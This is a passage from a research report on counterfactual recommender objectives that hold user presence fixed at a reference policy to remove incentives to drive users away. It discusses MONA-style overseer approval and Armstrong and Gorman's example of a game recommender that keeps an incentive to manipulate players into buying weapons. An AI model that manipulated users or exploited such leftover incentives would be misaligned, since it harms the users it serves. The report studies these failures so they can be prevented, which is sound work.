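In the 100-user example, the choice of reference affects the size of the loss but can't turn it into a gain, because easy-to-please users get less from the new recommender and hard-to-please users get the same. When one type gains and the other loses, the choice can determine whether the overall result is a gain or a loss. Suppose a different recommender lowers easy-to-please users from 10 hours to 9 and raises hard-to-please users from 2 hours to 4. The mixes for the second and third references below are invented for illustration, and the scores are this report's own calculations.

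| Reference policy | Easy / hard-to-please users | Old recommender | New recommender | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 60% / 40% | 6.8 | 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Random recommender | 80% / 20% | 8.4 | 8.0 | −0.4 |
| No recommender | 40% / 60% | 5.2 | 6.0 | +0.8 |

The random recommender has mostly easy-to-please users here because they are assumed to put up with poor suggestions. The service without a recommender has more hard-to-please users because they are assumed to be able to find what they want by searching. Changing these assumptions would change the mix of users.

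The current system is the easiest reference to observe, but its audience excludes people it has already driven away. In the earlier music example, half of all new listeners prefer niche music, but after ten rounds of retraining only 12% of the audience does. A platform that adopted the current system as its reference at that point would give niche listeners a weight of 12%. If it reset the reference after each launch, their weight could keep falling. Carroll and colleagues call the equivalent problem with initial preferences "reward lock-in".

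Farquhar and colleagues used a random recommender as the default for interests. It isn't designed to favour any type, but it can still drive people away. If it drives away everyone, as in Sparr's simulation, the reference population consists only of recent arrivals. If few leave, as in Kalra's experiment, the reference population might at first be similar to the current system's.

A service without a recommender might show posts in chronological order or offer only search. Platforms that keep some users on roughly chronological feeds could directly observe the population that would use such a service. But using this population as the reference gives little weight to people who use a service mainly for its recommendations, even though they may depend most on their quality.

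None of these references is neutral, because choosing one means deciding whose absence a platform should treat as normal. That is a complicated ethical decision, as Farquhar and colleagues say of deciding what counts as delicate. A platform could calculate the score under several references and compare the results. If they conflict, it has to decide whose gains and losses matter more.

### Losing users by accident

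Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. In the simulation, readers' interests aren't stable, since even random recommendations change them. Which users stay probably isn't stable either, because people leave when they get poor recommendations.

In the earlier music service example, the niche group falls towards 125 under ordinary retraining. If the service instead keeps the initial 60-to-40 weighting of mainstream and niche listeners, regardless of how many of each remain, the setting stays at 0.40. Departures by niche listeners then no longer shift the setting and drive out more of them, but the group still shrinks to about 347 because its error at that setting is high.

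The result is different under a policy reference, which scores the service on the population that would have been present if the setting had stayed at 0.40. That population is eventually 69% mainstream, so the service moves its setting to 0.31, and the niche group settles at about 261 (own calculations). In both cases, the service loses niche listeners because serving the average of the reference population well means serving the smaller group less well, not because it gains from their leaving.

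The objective can also reward good and harmful recommendations equally. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a recommender can show a user either what they prefer or something addictive. The user watches in both cases, so both policies earn the maximum reward. If addictive items also made some people leave later, a score that ignored departures would still rate the two policies equally (our extension of the example).

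One of the researchers behind the original work on control incentives agreed, in a reply to Armstrong and Gorman, that a system may influence a variable even when it has no incentive to control it. The concept had already been renamed "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish using a variable as a means from affecting it as a side effect.

### Ignoring signs that users will leave

An ordinary long-term objective gives a platform an incentive to keep users. Holding presence at its reference value removes that incentive, along with the incentive to drive users away. Suppose users spend 10 hours a month on the platform under one recommender but a fifth of them leave each month, while under another they spend 9.5 hours and 2% leave. With presence held fixed, the first recommender scores higher, 10 to 9.5. Over a year, however, the first yields 47 hours per starting user and the second 102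 (own calculation).

Such a system may also ignore warnings. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, describes an early version of the method, in which an AI system chooses its action as if that action had no effect on some event, such as someone pressing a button. A comment on the post gives an example in which a coin toss decides whether the button gets pressed. The system sees the coin, then makes either a paperclip, which earns a reward only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which earns one only if it isn't. The system should use the coin to choose, but its score is calculated as if the button were independent of the coin, so it always makes the product with the higher reward. If paperclips earn 3 and staples 2, it averages 1.5, while following the coin would average 2.5 (own calculation).

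A recommender could similarly disregard a user's shorter visits, even if they usually come before a departure. Farquhar and colleagues' version can avoid part of this problem because it forecasts the delicate part from the current situation. If the forecast takes the shorter visits into account, it can predict that the user would probably leave under the reference policy too. But persuading the user to stay still doesn't raise the recommender's score.

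Having an overseer judge long-term effects could restore some foresight. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. It proves that, in its causal diagrams, an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states, while an ordinary reinforcement learner does. On a platform, an overseer could withhold approval from recommendations likely to drive users away (own extension). This protection would depend on how well the overseer predicts departures.

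### A model that experiments can't fully check

A randomised test can show who would be present under the current system, but not how users who left the new recommender would have responded if they had stayed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own method. Experiments alone can't identify the quantity it optimises, except for effects one step ahead, because nobody can observe an action's later effects while the delicate part develops as if the system had acted differently. Researchers can calculate this quantity directly in a simulation, but they need further assumptions to estimate it on a real platform.

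Armstrong and Gorman show how a model can fit all the available data and still leave the unwanted incentive in place. In their example, a game company matches new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive weapon, so that the losers will want to buy one. To remove the incentive, the company scores each match as if it hadn't changed the player's opinion of the weapon. But the player also learns how to use the weapon during the match, so opinion and skill change together, and either can explain the purchases equally well. If the model attributes the purchases to skill, holding opinion fixed makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing the same opponents.

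More data may not settle the matter, because players whose skill changes but whose opinion doesn't are rare and may be unrepresentative. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys it for its looks. The system might then base its treatment of every player on that one artist.

Holding the audience fixed in the objective may not remove a music service's incentive to lose niche listeners. When those listeners leave, they also stop making playlists. The incentive remains if the service's model attributes the resulting rise in average use to the change in playlists (own extension).

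The diagram is also difficult to draw because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes, the right variables and arrows for a given training process are often ambiguous. Most of the theory covers simpler situations than a platform's. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes existing work on incentives as limited to one agent making one decision, whereas a platform makes many decisions and its users respond to them. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the analysis to changing incentives among several agents, but it uses teaching examples and leaves larger tests to future work.

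*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that analysing a causal diagram only describes incentives, and that we also need to measure whether an incentive built into a system changes its behaviour. A platform could measure this by training two recommenders that differ only in whether their score holds presence at the reference value, then randomly assigning existing and new users to them. If the counterfactual score works, fewer hard-to-please users should leave the recommender trained on it than leave the other. Counting those departures doesn't require the counterfactual model to be correct.
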